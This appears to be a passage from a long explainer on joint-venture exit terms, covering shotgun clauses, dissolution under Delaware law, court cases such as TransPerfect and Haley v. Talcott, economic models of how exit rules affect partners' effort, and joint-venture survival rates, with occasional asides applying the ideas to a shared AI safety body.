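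The result is therefore fairer when the weaker partner goes first. But the partner that runs the business every day is often both more capable and better informed, so this rule would make it the chooser, while the rule based on information would make it the proposer. Brooks and colleagues find that such a partner prefers a shotgun offer to a plain one, while the less capable and less informed partner would rather make a plain offer to sell. So where one partner manages and the other only invests, the clause favours the manager, who is also more likely to use it.

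An agreement could make the weaker partner the proposer if the difference in ability is obvious at signing. Landeo and Spier suggest that the partners consider another way of resolving deadlock if that partner is also likely to know less.

### When one partner has more cash

A shotgun price is fair only if the partner choosing whether to buy or sell can afford to buy. Suppose the venture is worth 400 in deadlock and 500 to either partner alone, but only one partner has money. The rich partner names a price of 10 for a half share. The poor partner would gain greatly by buying at that price, but if it cannot raise 10, it must sell a half that was worth 200 in deadlock. With more realistic sums, the rich partner can name the lowest price it knows the other cannot pay.

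According to Fleischer and Schneider, agreements generally give the chooser 30 to 60 days to raise the money for a buyout, and some let it pay later or bring in an outside buyer. A Canadian firm, the Shotgun Fund, specialises in providing finance to partners who need it for such a buyout.

The poor partner can also protect itself by proposing first. If it names a price of 249, the rich partner should prefer to buy, since that leaves it with 251 instead of 249. But if the rich partner sells, the poor one cannot pay. Landeo and Spier suggest that the agreement could cancel the offer in that case, or let the other partner buy the defaulter's shares at a discount. A proposer may also refuse to pay out of spite. In a Wisconsin dispute between two brothers, one named a price nearly three times the value of the other's stake, then refused to buy when his brother agreed to sell. The court eventually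 ordered the proposer to sell his own stake at market value.

One of the defences Gomtsyan lists is a minimum price. In this example, a minimum of 200 for a half share would leave the poor partner no worse off than before, though the rich partner would still keep the whole gain of 100. Fleischer and Schneider think a duty to name a good-faith estimate of the value would be difficult to apply.

They also describe a harsher version, the "deterrent approach". An independent procedure fixes the fair value, and the partner that did not start the process may then buy at a discount of, say, 20% or sell at a premium of 20%. If a half share is worth 250, that partner could buy for 200 or sell for 300. A partner without cash can sell at the higher price. But a partner with a good reason to leave would lose 50 by starting the process.

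Partners cannot rely on courts to correct a predatory price. In 1976 a Texas court reversed a sale in which one partner had made a low offer knowing that the other could not afford to buy, but the partner making the offer had also given inaccurate information about the business. In 1995 a federal court in Minnesota found no breach of duty in an offer clearly below market value, because the partner who made it had followed the agreement.

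### Carlsberg, Scottish & Newcastle and Baltic Beverages

Money and information both mattered in a dispute between Carlsberg and Scottish & Newcastle (S&N) over Baltic Beverages Holding, the market leader in Russia. The two brewers owned it jointly under an agreement with a shotgun clause. In 2007 Carlsberg apparently wanted the whole business, but instead of naming a price under the clause, it joined Heineken in a bid for S&N itself, including S&N's shares in the venture.

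John Nicolson, who chaired the venture and also worked for S&N, said that Carlsberg thought the bid meant "they can get BBH on the cheap". S&N asked an arbitration tribunal in Stockholm to confirm that Carlsberg had broken their agreement by trying to win control without using the clause. By April 2008, after months of costly negotiations, S&N had accepted the takeover, although the tribunal's decision was not due until July.

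Brooks and colleagues present the case as one where a partner avoided a shotgun offer because it would have had to name a fair price. Nicolson's remark that he and Carlsberg both knew what the venture was worth, while Heineken did not, fits this reading. In the Brooks model, a partner in that position gains most from a plain offer. But Nicolson was on the side resisting the bid, and Carlsberg may have had a simpler motive. If it had named a price, S&N could have bought at that price, and Carlsberg would have lost the business it wanted. The clause is a poor tool for a partner that is determined to buy, or determined to sell.

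### Whether an unused clause still affects bargaining

A shotgun clause could affect how partners separate even if nobody triggers it. In the venture worth 400 in deadlock and 500 to either partner alone, if both partners have enough money but no shotgun clause, each would accept anything over 200 for its half and pay up to 300 for the other half, so the price could settle anywhere in between. With the clause, either partner can secure 250 by naming that price. According to Landeo and Spier, neither will then agree to sell for less or pay more. Spier told the law blog New York Business Divorce that the clause makes extreme demands less likely to succeed.

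This seems to contradict her earlier work with Brooks, in which a partner making a plain offer could take the whole gain despite the clause. But the earlier model assumes that the partners stay together after a refusal, while in the later example the partner that refuses can then trigger the clause. The later assumption is closer to most agreements, which let either partner propose, so the disciplining effect is plausible where the partners are roughly equal.

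If so, the survey is poor evidence that shotgun clauses fail. Partners who know what price the clause would produce can agree on it without triggering the clause. But the survey results would be the same if partners were afraid to name a price and stayed in a bad venture. A better test would compare the prices of negotiated exits from ventures with and without the clause, but Brooks and colleagues note that field data on exits are generally unavailable.

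The threat also favours the richer partner. A rich partner that could use the clause to buy a half share for 10 has no reason to offer 250 in negotiations. Fleischer and Schneider believe the clause is useful mainly because its result is uncertain and final, which pushes partners to resume negotiating. But they note that a partner too poor to buy may do anything it can to avoid the procedure. They think German courts might refuse to enforce the clause in such a case, as they have done with terms that let some owners expel others arbitrarily. In a safety body owned by AI companies with very different amounts of cash, a poorer owner might stop objecting to weak testing rules, because a deadlock would let a richer rival buy it out cheaply.

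## Dissolution, and what each partner takes away

Options and shotgun clauses keep a business going under one of its owners. If neither partner can afford to buy, or a court has to separate them, the company may dissolve instead. Dissolution ends the company as a legal person, but the business can survive if someone buys it whole.

### Winding up, step by step

Many American joint ventures choose Delaware law, which sets out a typical order of events. The partners must first decide to dissolve, usually by a board resolution and majority vote, though the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* also allows them to do so by the written consent of every shareholder. In a 50:50 venture, both routes require both partners to agree. The company then stops trading but continues to exist for at least three years to finish lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts.

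The company pays its creditors before its owners. It can notify creditors and give them at least 60 days to submit claims. It also has to set money aside for claims likely to arise in the next five to ten years, such as a claim from a waterworks whose pump fails long after the pump maker and sensor maker have closed their venture. If the company pays its owners and then can't cover its remaining debts, creditors can pursue the owners, but no owner has to return more than it received.

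The company then sells its assets, separately or together, or the partners divide them. Sometimes a business splits into two that both carry on. Landeo and Spier recount how an arbitrator separated the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from its consulting arm in 2000. The accountants had believed they were entitled to $14.5 billion, but the consultants, who renamed their firm Accenture, paid them $1 billion.

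Whatever remains goes to the owners. Shareholders in a corporation normally receive it in proportion to their shares, but under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, members of a limited liability company (LLC) first get back what they contributed. Suppose the pump venture is an LLC with $30 million left after paying its debts. The pump maker contributed $16 million and the sensor maker $10 million, and they share profits equally. They take back their contributions and split the other $4 million, so the pump maker gets $18 million and the sensor maker $12 million. In a corporation with equal shares, each would get $15 million. A partner that had lent the venture money would recover the loan before either partner received anything as an owner.

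### When closing destroys value

Closing a business destroys value if someone would pay more for the whole than buyers would pay for the parts. The parts of the pump venture are worth $30 million after debts, but the whole is worth $100 million to the pump maker, so closing it loses $70 million that a buyout would keep. Much of that value comes from things that disappear when trading stops, such as a trained team and customers' confidence.

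Dissolution destroys little value if the company owns only a plot of land, which an outside buyer can use as well as the partners can. Closing a business that loses money every month may even preserve value.

Closing the venture can benefit one partner even if it leaves the two worse off overall. The pump maker would have to pay about $40 million to buy out the sensor maker's half. If it could buy the machines cheaply at a closing sale and rehire the engineers, it might rebuild most of the business for less. The sensor maker can protect itself with a term that requires the partners to offer the business for sale as a whole before they break it up.

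### What the law provides when the contract is silent

Partners who write no exit terms get the default rules for their type of organisation. Landeo and Spier note that American courts generally apply partnership law to joint ventures. This matters most for ventures whose partners never form a company, because corporations and LLCs have their own statutes.

Under the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, the model for partnership law in most American states, any partner can end a partnership at will by giving notice. A partner can also leave early from a partnership formed for a fixed term or a particular project, but the Act calls this wrongful, and the leaver owes damages for the harm it causes to the partnership and the other partners. If the remaining partners continue the business, they can subtract the damages from the price of the leaver's share and can usually delay payment until the term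 ends.

Suppose a partner leaves a ten-year partnership in its fourth year. Its share is worth $40 million, and the other partners lose $12 million because they have to replace its technology. The departing partner gets $28 million plus interest, perhaps not until the tenth year. The calculation doesn't include harm to anyone outside the partnership.

A partner who can end the partnership at any time must still act in good faith. In *Page v. Page* (1961), the California Supreme Court considered a linen-supply partnership that had lost money for years and then became profitable when an air force base opened nearby. The court held that either partner could end the partnership, but that one who did so to keep the new profits for himself, without paying the other fairly for them, would be acting wrongfully.

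| Form | Can one partner leave? | Who can choose to dissolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership at will | Yes, at any time | Any partner |
| Partnership for a term | Yes, but it owes damages if it leaves early | All the partners, or at least half of those remaining after a wrongful departure |
| Delaware LLC | Not before dissolution | Members with more than two thirds of the profit shares |
| Delaware corporation | Only by selling its shares | The board and a majority of the shares, or every shareholder |

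The partners can change most of these rules by contract. If they don't, equal owners of a company could block each other indefinitely. Delaware therefore lets its Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, intervene in some cases.

### Delaware's way out for two equal owners

Section 273 of Delaware's corporation law applies to a joint venture with two shareholders, each owning half. Either can file a petition with a plan for ending the venture and disposing of its assets. If the two don't agree on a plan within three months, or don't complete it within a year, the court may dissolve the company and appoint someone to wind it up.

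The petitioner doesn't have to prove a breach or show that the business is failing. Section 273 therefore gives each partner something close to a right to leave at will, even if the shareholders' agreement never mentions one. The partners can exclude the section in the company's charter or in a written agreement, and they should do so expressly if they want a lock-up to hold.

The court doesn't have to close the business. *Joint Venture Dissolution Under Section 273 Appropriate Remedies*, a note by the law firm Fox Rothschild, describes a 2002 case in which the court approved a plan to sell a venture as a working business to one of its two equal owners.

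Section 273 doesn't help partners who agree to part but can't agree on who gets what. Zurn (2025), in *In Re Petition for Dissolution of M7 Energy Development Corporation*, refused to apply it to two companies whose equal owners agreed that the ventures should end and disputed only the intellectual property. Zurn granted the companies the right to use that intellectual property but did not dissolve them. The owners who had brought the case said the delay could cost them a $50 million deal. An agreement settling in advance who owned the technology would probably have spared them the lawsuit.

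### Haley v. Talcott: a buyout clause with a gap

*Haley v. Talcott* (Strine, 2004) showed that a detailed exit clause can still fail in court. Matthew Haley managed a seafood restaurant in Delaware that Gregory Talcott owned, and each held half of the LLC that owned the land beneath it. They fell out in 2003, and Talcott barred Haley from the restaurant. Haley wanted to end the restaurant's lease and sell the land, but he needed Talcott's vote. Talcott benefited from the deadlock because his restaurant could keep renting the land for $6,000 a month.

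Under their agreement, either owner could give notice that he was leaving. The remaining owner could then buy the other's half at fair market value, which arbitrators would determine if the two couldn't agree. If the remaining owner chose not to buy, the company would close. The land was worth $1.8 million and the LLC had borrowed $720,000 to buy it, so a half share was worth more than $500,000.

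But both men had personally guaranteed the whole mortgage. The buyout clause didn't release the departing member from his guarantee, and nobody could force the bank to release him. Haley would have remained liable for the debts of a company he no longer owned or controlled. Strine therefore ordered the LLC to dissolve and sell the land, and left both men free to bid for it.

Strine suggested that a fair exit clause might have been a good reason to refuse dissolution. He also pointed out that the agreement never required an unhappy owner to use the buyout instead of going to court, and that partners who want that requirement should write it into their contract. They could also require the buyer to repay the loan, or obtain the bank's release, before the sale takes effect.

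### TransPerfect: a sale without a buyout clause

Section 226 covers Delaware corporations more generally. It lets the court appoint a custodian, an outsider with powers over the company, in three situations:

- The shareholders are too divided to elect new directors.
- A split between the directors threatens the business with irreparable harm, and the shareholders can't end the split.
- The company has abandoned its business without winding it up.

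The custodian normally keeps the business running, but the court instead ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a translation company with more than 3,500 full-time employees.

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe had founded the company together. Elting held 50 of its 100 shares, Shawe held 49 and his mother held one, so section 273 did not strictly apply. They had no buyout agreement. By 2014 they were suing each other, and Shawe had secretly read Elting's emails. The company was still profitable, but senior staff blamed the feud for resignations. It had also bought no other businesses since 2013, though acquisitions had been an important source of revenue.

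In *Shawe v. Elting*, the Court of Chancery considered three remedies (Seitz, 2017). The first was to do nothing, but the damage would continue, and Shawe's conduct made it unlikely that an outsider would pay Elting a fair price. The second was to appoint a custodian to break tied votes, but the founders were young enough that the custodian might have to do so for decades. After mediation failed, the court chose the third, a sale of the company.

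The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that decision, with Justice Karen Valihura dissenting. Seitz, writing for the majority, reasoned that selling TransPerfect whole would protect its employees and bring the owners more money than selling its assets separately. Valihura argued that the statute let the court sell the company's assets but not shares that belonged to the shareholders, and that nobody had cited an earlier section 226 case in which a court had ordered such a sale over a shareholder's objection. A law review article, also titled *Shawe v. Elting* (2018), argues that the majority read "irreparable harm" too broadly.

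According to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018), the court approved an auction in November 2017 and the resulting sale in February 2018. The buyer was Shawe, who had fought the sale. A shotgun clause might have led to a similar result years earlier, at far lower cost.

### When a court refuses

A partner that relies on a court to dissolve the venture may be unable to leave. In *NCP US Terminals LP v. Odfjell Terminals US Holdings, LLC* (McCormick, 2026), the court refused to dissolve an LLC that owns chemical storage terminals in Houston and Charleston. The investment firm Northleaf held 49% and the Norwegian shipping group Odfjell held 51%, and each appointed half the board. In 2023 Odfjell offered $204 million for Northleaf's stake, and Northleaf rejected the offer. Odfjell's staff then proposed withholding payments to the owners as a "bargaining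 chip", and Northleaf refused to extend the company's loan.

McCormick found that Odfjell had kept to the agreement, which required the board to consider the interests of the company but not those of its owners. The partners disagreed over whether to borrow money to pay themselves, but this did not stop the terminals from operating. A custodian had already dealt with the urgent problem, the expiring loan. The agreement had no procedure for breaking a deadlock, but the court did not treat that as a reason to close a working business.

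The agreement also barred the company and its board from dissolving the business without both owners' consent. McCormick held that this did not prevent an owner from petitioning the court for dissolution. Partners that want to rule out such petitions have to waive the right explicitly. The Court of Chancery enforced such a waiver in 2008, in *R&R Capital v. Buck & Doe Run Valley Farms*.

### Technology, data and people

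A patent is harder to divide than money. One partner can take it and license it to the other, or each can take the rights for a different industry. They can also own it jointly, but under American law each co-owner may then use the patent and license it to others without asking the other or sharing the income. Rival co-owners may compete to sell licences until the patent earns almost nothing. Usually, neither can sue someone who copies the invention unless the other joins the case.

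Know-how is harder to divide because engineers remember what they learned. The partners can agree on who gets the notebooks and software, and a confidentiality clause can limit what a departing partner may use or reveal. If the confidentiality duty ends after five years, any secret that is still valuable loses its protection. Some contracts let staff use whatever they remember without notes, which may remove most of the confidentiality duty.

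Each partner can take a full copy of the venture's data, but the data may be worth less once a competitor has it too. Privacy law may prevent a partner from using personal data for a new purpose. In an AI safety body, test questions would need special protection, because a company that left with them could train its models to pass the tests. The company might also know about weaknesses in its rivals' models.

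The partners can send borrowed staff back to their employers, but the venture's own employees choose where to work. A temporary limit on hiring them protects the partner that keeps the business. American competition authorities treat a bare agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff as illegal, though they may accept a narrow one that a genuine joint venture needs. California, where many AI companies are based, bans most contracts that stop employees from working for a competitor, but it lets an owner selling its stake in a business promise not to compete.

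A promise not to compete can matter as much as the price. When the fashion designer Tory Burch and her former husband Christopher fought over their company in 2012, they disagreed about both the value of his stake and whether he could start a cheaper competing brand. Landeo and Spier use the case to show how bitter business separations can become.

The business may also depend on the departing partner for payroll, computing or supplies. Ankura advises partners to guarantee important services for at least 18 to 24 months after a buyout. The pump venture would need the sensor maker's software for at least that long, and would need a lease if the pump maker, which owns the land, left.

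### One buyout price, three licences

A battery maker and a carmaker each own half of a research company that has invented a fast-charging battery. The carmaker leaves, and the battery maker buys its half for $30 million. With exclusive rights to the invention, the company is worth $80 million to the battery maker.

The carmaker may want a licence to make the batteries for its own cars. The licence would be worth $25 million to the carmaker, but the company would lose a customer and be worth only $65 million. If the carmaker could also license the invention to other battery makers, its rights would be worth $30 million and the company $45 million.

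| What the carmaker keeps | Battery maker ends with | Carmaker ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | $50 million | $30 million | $80 million |
| A licence for its own cars | $35 million | $55 million | $90 million |
| A licence it can pass on to others | $15 million | $60 million | $75 million |

The price is $30 million in every row, but the battery maker does better without a licence and the carmaker does better with one. The licence for the carmaker's own cars produces the largest total, because both firms can use the invention without much harm to each other. At a price of $20 million, that licence would leave each firm with $45 million, compared with $40 million each from an equal split without a licence.

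If the partners fix the price first, the carmaker will ask for the broadest licence, which gains it $5 million over the narrower one and costs the battery maker $20 million. The partners should therefore agree on the licence and the price together, and tell any appraiser which rights the company will keep. An appraiser who assumed exclusive rights would price the half at $40 million. If the carmaker then kept a licence for its own cars, the battery maker would be paying for exclusivity it didn't have.

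### Keeping the company alive

A continuation clause keeps the venture going with the remaining partners when one leaves. A partnership at will needs such a clause because a partner's notice to leave would otherwise dissolve it. A Delaware LLC continues by default when a member resigns, is expelled or goes bankrupt. If the last member leaves, that member's legal representative can agree within 90 days to continue the company, unless the LLC agreement rules this out. Alternatively, the agreement can provide for a new member to join.

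The clause keeps the company in existence but doesn't replace the funding lost when a partner leaves. Suppose five companies contribute $20 million each to a shared laboratory. If one leaves, the others must pay $25 million each to keep the same budget, and if a second leaves, the remaining three must pay over $33 million each. Every departure gives the remaining companies a stronger reason to leave. The agreement therefore has to specify who covers the missing money and whether the laboratory keeps the departing company's technology. It also has to change any voting rule that requires that company's consent.

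The remaining partners can still close the company. With five equal owners, four can dissolve a Delaware LLC under the default rule, and three can dissolve a corporation if the board agrees. The owners can require a larger vote. Outsiders have no say under these rules.

Delaware gives outsiders slightly more protection if the organisation is a charitable corporation without shares rather than an equity joint venture. Anyone who petitions to end such a corporation under section 273 must send the state's attorney general a copy within a week. FindLaw's *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* reproduces a similar duty for petitions under section 226. These provisions only require notice and don't give the attorney general a veto, and they don't apply when the members vote to close the organisation themselves.

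## How exit terms change effort inside the venture

Exit terms affect a venture long before anyone leaves. A shareholders' agreement can require a partner to lend ten engineers, but it can't easily require the ten best, or make them care about the result. Economists call such effort non-contractible because, even if the partners can see it, no court could measure it well enough to enforce a promise about it.

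Joint ownership discourages effort. A partner with half the shares bears the whole cost of its extra work but receives only half of the gain. It will therefore stop once another $1 million of effort adds less than $2 million to the venture, although the partners together would profit as long as it added more than $1 million. Exit terms can reduce or worsen this problem because they determine how much of the gain each partner eventually keeps.

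### An option that rewards the first investor

*Sequential Investments and Options to Own* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1998) shows that a fixed-price call option can give the seller a reason to improve the business when the partners invest one after the other. Otherwise, a seller who expects a buyout at a fixed price has little reason to do so. The paper's example is Arcor, a German telephone company set up in 1997. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, held 50.2% and had to build a cable network along its tracks for DM 4–5 billion. Mannesmann, AT&T and Unisource were to develop the products and find customers. They held an option to raise their joint stake to 74.9% in 1999 at a price fixed in advance.

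In a simplified version, a railway owns the whole company and invests first. A telephone company sees what the railway has built, makes its own investment, and then decides whether to buy the company at an agreed price. Suppose the best plan is for the railway to spend $20 million and the telephone company $10 million, which creates a business worth $70 million. The partners set the price at $60 million. If the telephone company buys, it breaks even, and the railway keeps the whole gain of $40 million. They can share that gain through a payment when they sign.

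If the railway spends only $15 million, the finished business might be worth $62 million. The telephone company won't spend $70 million in total to get it, so it invests nothing and leaves the railway with an unfinished network. If the railway spends $25 million and the business is worth $73 million, the railway still receives only $60 million. The railway therefore does best by spending exactly $20 million. Nobody has to prove in court how well the railway worked, because the telephone company judges the work when it decides whether to buy. Nöldeke and Schmidt prove that in their model no permanent allocation of ownership, whether sole or joint, leads both firms to invest efficiently.

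The partners might agree on a lower price after the railway has cut corners, since both lose if the telephone company invests nothing. Cutting corners still isn't worthwhile for the railway, because the most the two could then gain together is $37 million, and the railway gets $40 million by doing the job properly.

The exercise date matters more. If the telephone company must decide before it makes its own investment, it can let the option lapse even when the railway has done good work, and then bargain for a lower price. The option should therefore stay open until after the telephone company has invested. Alternatively, the telephone company can lend the railway the $60 million at the start and later choose whether to be repaid or take ownership.

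Nöldeke and Schmidt acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Their result requires the telephone company to invest efficiently if it will own the business and not at all if it won't. It also holds only when uncertainty is small, because if demand for telephone lines could collapse, the buyer might turn down a network that the railway had built well. Their model transfers the whole company, so it doesn't explain why Arcor's option covered only some of the shares.

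### Too many break-ups, or too much investment

Exit terms can distort investment even when nobody can shirk. In *Partnership Dissolution, Complementarity, and Investment Incentives* (Li and Wolfstetter, 2004), two equal partners agree on the investment together and split its cost. One of them then privately discovers a new business opportunity. The two can exploit it together if it fits the venture; otherwise, the partner that found it can use it only as sole owner. The partners should separate only if the opportunity doesn't fit, because separating destroys the benefit of combining their skills.

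In one of the paper's examples, the best investment is 2.5 units. The venture is then worth 10, or 22 with an opportunity that fits it. If one partner owned the business alone, it would be worth only 2.5, or 14.5 if that partner had found the opportunity.

Under a shotgun clause, the partner with the opportunity can name a price of 1.25 for a half share, and the other will sell, since the whole business is worth only 2.5 to it alone. The buyer ends up with 14.5 less 1.25, or 13.25. If it instead shared an opportunity that fits the venture, it would get half of 22, or 11. It therefore buys the other out, although this reduces the total value from 22 to 14.5.

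The partners foresee this when they invest. In this example, they invest 4 units instead of 2.5, which makes the joint business valuable enough that a partner no longer gains by taking a shared opportunity for itself. In the paper's other example, where their skills complement each other less, deterring these break-ups would cost too much, so they accept the break-ups. They invest 1.375 units instead of 1.75 because they will more often lose the benefits of investing together. By the paper's formulas, the clause reduces the venture's expected net value by 9% to 10% in both examples.

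A simple call option avoids the loss by setting a higher price. Suppose either partner can buy the other's half for 3.5. A partner with an opportunity that fits the venture gets 11 whether it buys or stays, so it has no reason to leave. If the opportunity doesn't fit, staying would give it only 5, so it buys. The partners can then safely invest the efficient 2.5. But to set that price, they must know at signing what a future opportunity will be worth, and practical guides usually describe such a price as too hard to find.

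Li and Wolfstetter also consider giving the other partner a veto over the break-up. A partner that wants to leave must then offer at least 5, the value of the other's half of the continuing venture, and in this example it will do so only if the opportunity doesn't fit. However, a veto can block every break-up if the other partner always suspects that an offer to buy means there is an opportunity they could have shared.

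### Whose project the staff work on

Staff can also work hard on the wrong thing. *Termination and Coordination in Partnerships* (Minehart and Neeman, 1999) studies ventures such as one between a large drug company and a small laboratory. The laboratory can steer the research towards a product that suits the drug company or one that it could use itself. Either choice costs it the same, and the drug company can't see which one it chooses. The venture always ends in a break-up, when each firm knows what the product is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other.

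In the main example, if the laboratory cooperates, the product is worth between 0 and 2 to the drug company and between 0 and 1 to the laboratory. If the laboratory follows its own plan, both values have the same upper limit, which is at most about 1.4. Cooperation produces more in total, but the laboratory will cooperate only if the exit terms give it part of the drug company's gain.

A shotgun clause works well at getting the laboratory to cooperate if the laboratory is the proposer, because it can name a high price and expect the drug company to buy. With the best division of shares, the venture earns at least 96.5% of the maximum possible profit. Raising the price is riskier for the laboratory in a sealed-bid auction, because if it bids high and the drug company bids low, it ends up owning a product it doesn't want. Once the upper limit under the laboratory's own plan passes about 1.2,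 no division of shares makes it cooperate under the auction, and the venture earns at most 87% of the maximum. The auction results are approximate, because the model allows only simple bidding rules.

The auction is still slightly better at giving the finished product to the firm that values it more. Most research on shotgun clauses starts at the break-up, so a similar comparison would miss the clause's main advantage here. Rival AI companies could have the same problem in a shared safety body if one had its staff develop tests that suited its own models.

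Dividing the shares involves a similar conflict. In this example, the drug company should own 75% for the shotgun clause to break up the venture efficiently, because it will probably end up as the owner and would have less to buy. But a laboratory with only 25% may gain too little from a high price to have a reason to cooperate, so the partners may have to give it a larger share.

### When a costly exit becomes a trap

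Partners can also encourage effort by making failure more painful. Suppose two firms each own half of a venture developing a medical scanner. Each firm can send its best engineers, which costs it $6 million in lost work elsewhere, or send ordinary ones at no extra cost. The chance of success is 20% if neither firm sends its best engineers, 40% if one does and 60% if both do.

Success is worth $40 million to each partner. If the venture fails, the partners can close it and recover $15 million each, minus an exit cost such as legal fees, or keep it running and lose $5 million each.

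When exit is free, a partner that sends its best engineers raises its chance of receiving $40 million instead of $15 million by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth $5 million, but sending the engineers costs $6 million, so neither partner sends them. If exit also costs $6 million, each partner receives only $9 million if the venture fails. The same 20 points are then worth $6.2 million, so both partners send their best engineers.

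| Exit cost for each partner | Best engineers sent? | Chance of success | What each partner does after failure | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | No | 20% | Leaves with $15 million | $20.0 million |
| $4 million | No | 20% | Leaves with $11 million | $16.8 million |
| $6 million | Yes | 60% | Leaves with $9 million | $21.6 million |
| $12 million | Yes | 60% | Leaves with $3 million | $19.2 million |
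| $25 million | Yes | 60% | Stays and loses $5 million | $16.0 million |

An exit cost of $4 million is too small to change either partner's effort, so it only does harm. Raising the cost from $6 million to $12 million doesn't improve effort further, but it makes each failure more expensive. At $25 million, each partner would lose $10 million by closing a failed venture and $5 million by continuing it, so both prefer to continue. On average, they do worse than if exit were free.

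An exit cost is also useless if effort has too little influence on success. If each team of top engineers raised the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, no exit cost would persuade the partners to send them. A partner can limit its loss to $5 million by staying, so avoiding failure is worth at most $45 million to it, and a 10-point increase in the chance of success is worth at most $4.5 million.

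The partners must also believe that they will have to pay the cost. Once the venture has failed, both would gain by agreeing to waive it, and if they expect to do that, the cost won't affect their effort. Having each partner pay the other a fee wouldn't help either, because the two fees would cancel out when they closed the venture together.

### Leaving the clause out on purpose

British Telecommunications and AT&T left a termination clause out of the agreement for Concert, their joint venture, to show their commitment. *Termination Clauses in Partnerships* (Comino, Nicolò and Tedeschi, 2005) uses the case to introduce a model of why this might work. The published version (Comino, Nicolò and Tedeschi, 2010) specifies that the missing term is the rule for dividing the partners' joint assets if the venture ends early. Without that rule, an early end sometimes leads to a lawsuit, and the prospect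 of one makes the partners work harder to avoid failure.

In the 2005 version, the asset left after a failure is useful to only one partner, and only that partner knows its value. That partner offers to buy the asset, and the other can accept or go to court for half of the true value. Suppose the asset is equally likely to be worth $20 million or $40 million, and a court case costs $10 million in total. A buyer with a $40 million asset sometimes offers $10 million, as if it were worth only $20 million. The seller refuses some $10 million offers to discourage this bluff. By the paper's formulas, the partners end up in court after 37.5% of failures, which adds $3.75 million to the average cost of failing.

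Private information also keeps the partners from adding the missing term later. If one partner proposes it, the other suspects that the proposer has learned the asset is valuable and wants to get it cheaply, and so refuses. In the model, partners can't get the same effect by writing a deliberately wasteful exit clause, because they would renegotiate it or be better off with an efficient one.

With an efficient clause, each partner makes only half the efficient effort. Leaving the clause out raises effort, though still not to the efficient level, and the extra effort may not be worth the legal costs. By the formulas in the 2005 version, the project must succeed roughly two thirds of the time for the partners to gain. But that version assumes that effort is expensive, which seems to keep the chance of success below one half. The 2010 article still concludes that partners may prefer to leave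 the clause out. In the scanner example, they gained at a 60% chance of success because effort was all or nothing, so a small exit cost had a large effect.

A missing exit clause isn't good evidence that the partners left it out on purpose. Comino and colleagues cite a 2000 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which fewer than half of firms entering an alliance had a formal exit plan, and many of the firms without one may simply have neglected it. The abstract of another version of *Termination Clauses in Partnerships* suggests that leaving the clause out suits research alliances and partners that aren't rivals. A safety body owned by competing AI companies would be a research alliance, but its partners would be rivals.

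### A right to leave that disciplines the other side

An easy exit can also encourage effort, if one partner does the work and the other can leave with the results. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) examines 580 biotechnology agreements from 1980 to 2001. These are generally research contracts rather than equity joint ventures, typically between a drug company that pays and a smaller firm that does most of the research. The sample excludes deals in which the financing firm owned at least half of the research firm or had an option to buy it.

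The financing firm's main worry is that its money will pay for other work. The research firms in the sample had signed an average of 6.4 other research agreements in the previous three years. Their scientists also had academic interests. In a smaller sample, the research firms' patents cited about twice as many non-patent sources, mostly scientific articles, as the financing firms' patents.

If the contract names a specific drug candidate, the financing firm can check whether the researchers are working on it. If it doesn't name one, then in Lerner and Malmendier's model the firm should have the right to end the agreement for any reason and take broad rights to the intellectual property. Researchers who divert the money then risk losing discoveries they value. The firm has a reason not to abuse this right, because it would lose the researchers' help in finishing the product and might owe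 a termination payment.

About 39% of the contracts let the financing firm leave without a specific triggering event, under a broad definition that includes leaving for "breach". Only 11% also gave the firm broad rights to the intellectual property. Both rights appeared together in 15% of agreements without an identifiable drug candidate and 9% of the others. After Lerner and Malmendier controlled for other features of the deals, agreements without a candidate had roughly twice the odds of including both. The right to leave without the intellectual property showed no such pattern.

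This supports the model's account of when firms choose the clause, but it doesn't show that the clause made researchers work harder. The arrangement also depends on clearly separate roles, with one partner paying and the other doing the research. In an equity venture where both partners contribute staff, a partner that could leave with the technology might neglect its own work and still threaten the other.

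### Why the models disagree

The best exit terms differ between the models mainly because partners leave for different reasons in each. In Comino and colleagues' model, partners leave because the project has failed, and effort makes failure less likely, so harsh exit terms encourage effort. In Li and Wolfstetter's, a partner leaves because it has found something better, regardless of how hard anyone worked. Making exit more expensive can then prevent harmful departures, but also useful ones. Banal-Estañol and Ippolito (2011) reach a similarly mixed result for private equity funds, whose investors may later find a better investment. The best contract includes either penalties for withdrawing money or a right to leave without fault, depending on the circumstances.

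The order of work also matters. Nöldeke and Schmidt's option works because the buyer can inspect one partner's finished investment before committing itself. If both partners work at the same time, the decision to buy depends on their combined effort, and the price can't be used to reward each of them separately. The option also requires that the partners can see each other's work. In Minehart and Neeman's model they can't, so the exit terms have to make cooperation profitable without anyone monitoring it.

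The owners of a shared AI safety body would probably all contribute at the same time, and a company might want to leave for an advantage elsewhere even if the research was going well. Like a lock-up, an exit cost could then keep the company in the body but would do little to make it send good researchers.

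## How long joint ventures last and why they end

In well-known studies, between one third and two thirds of international joint ventures eventually break up. Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998), in *The Impact of Joint Venture Status on the Longevity of Japanese Stakes*, cite these figures but say their meaning is unclear. The share depends partly on how long ago the ventures began. A researcher counting in 2000 will find few endings if most of the ventures began in 1998 and many if most began in 1980. The average age at which ventures ended doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves out the longest-lived ones, which are still running.

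### How researchers measure survival

The usual solution is to calculate a hazard rate, the share of ventures running at the start of a period that end during it. Bruce Kogut explains the method in Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, using the 92 American manufacturing ventures on which he tested his option theory. To find the rate for the third year, he removes the ventures that ended in the first two years and those that are still running but haven't yet reached the age of three. He then divides the number that ended in the third year by the number left. A young venture therefore counts toward the rates for its early years but isn't treated as a success or a failure in later ones.

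Mata and Portugal (2010), in *The Instability of Joint Ventures*, applied the method to a much larger sample of 2,234 ventures between Portuguese and foreign owners that began between 1983 and 1999. They used an annual government survey of every firm in Portugal with paid employees. The table gives their survival figures for selected years and the hazard rates those figures imply.

| Year of life | Still a joint venture at the end of the year | Hazard rate during the year |
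|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
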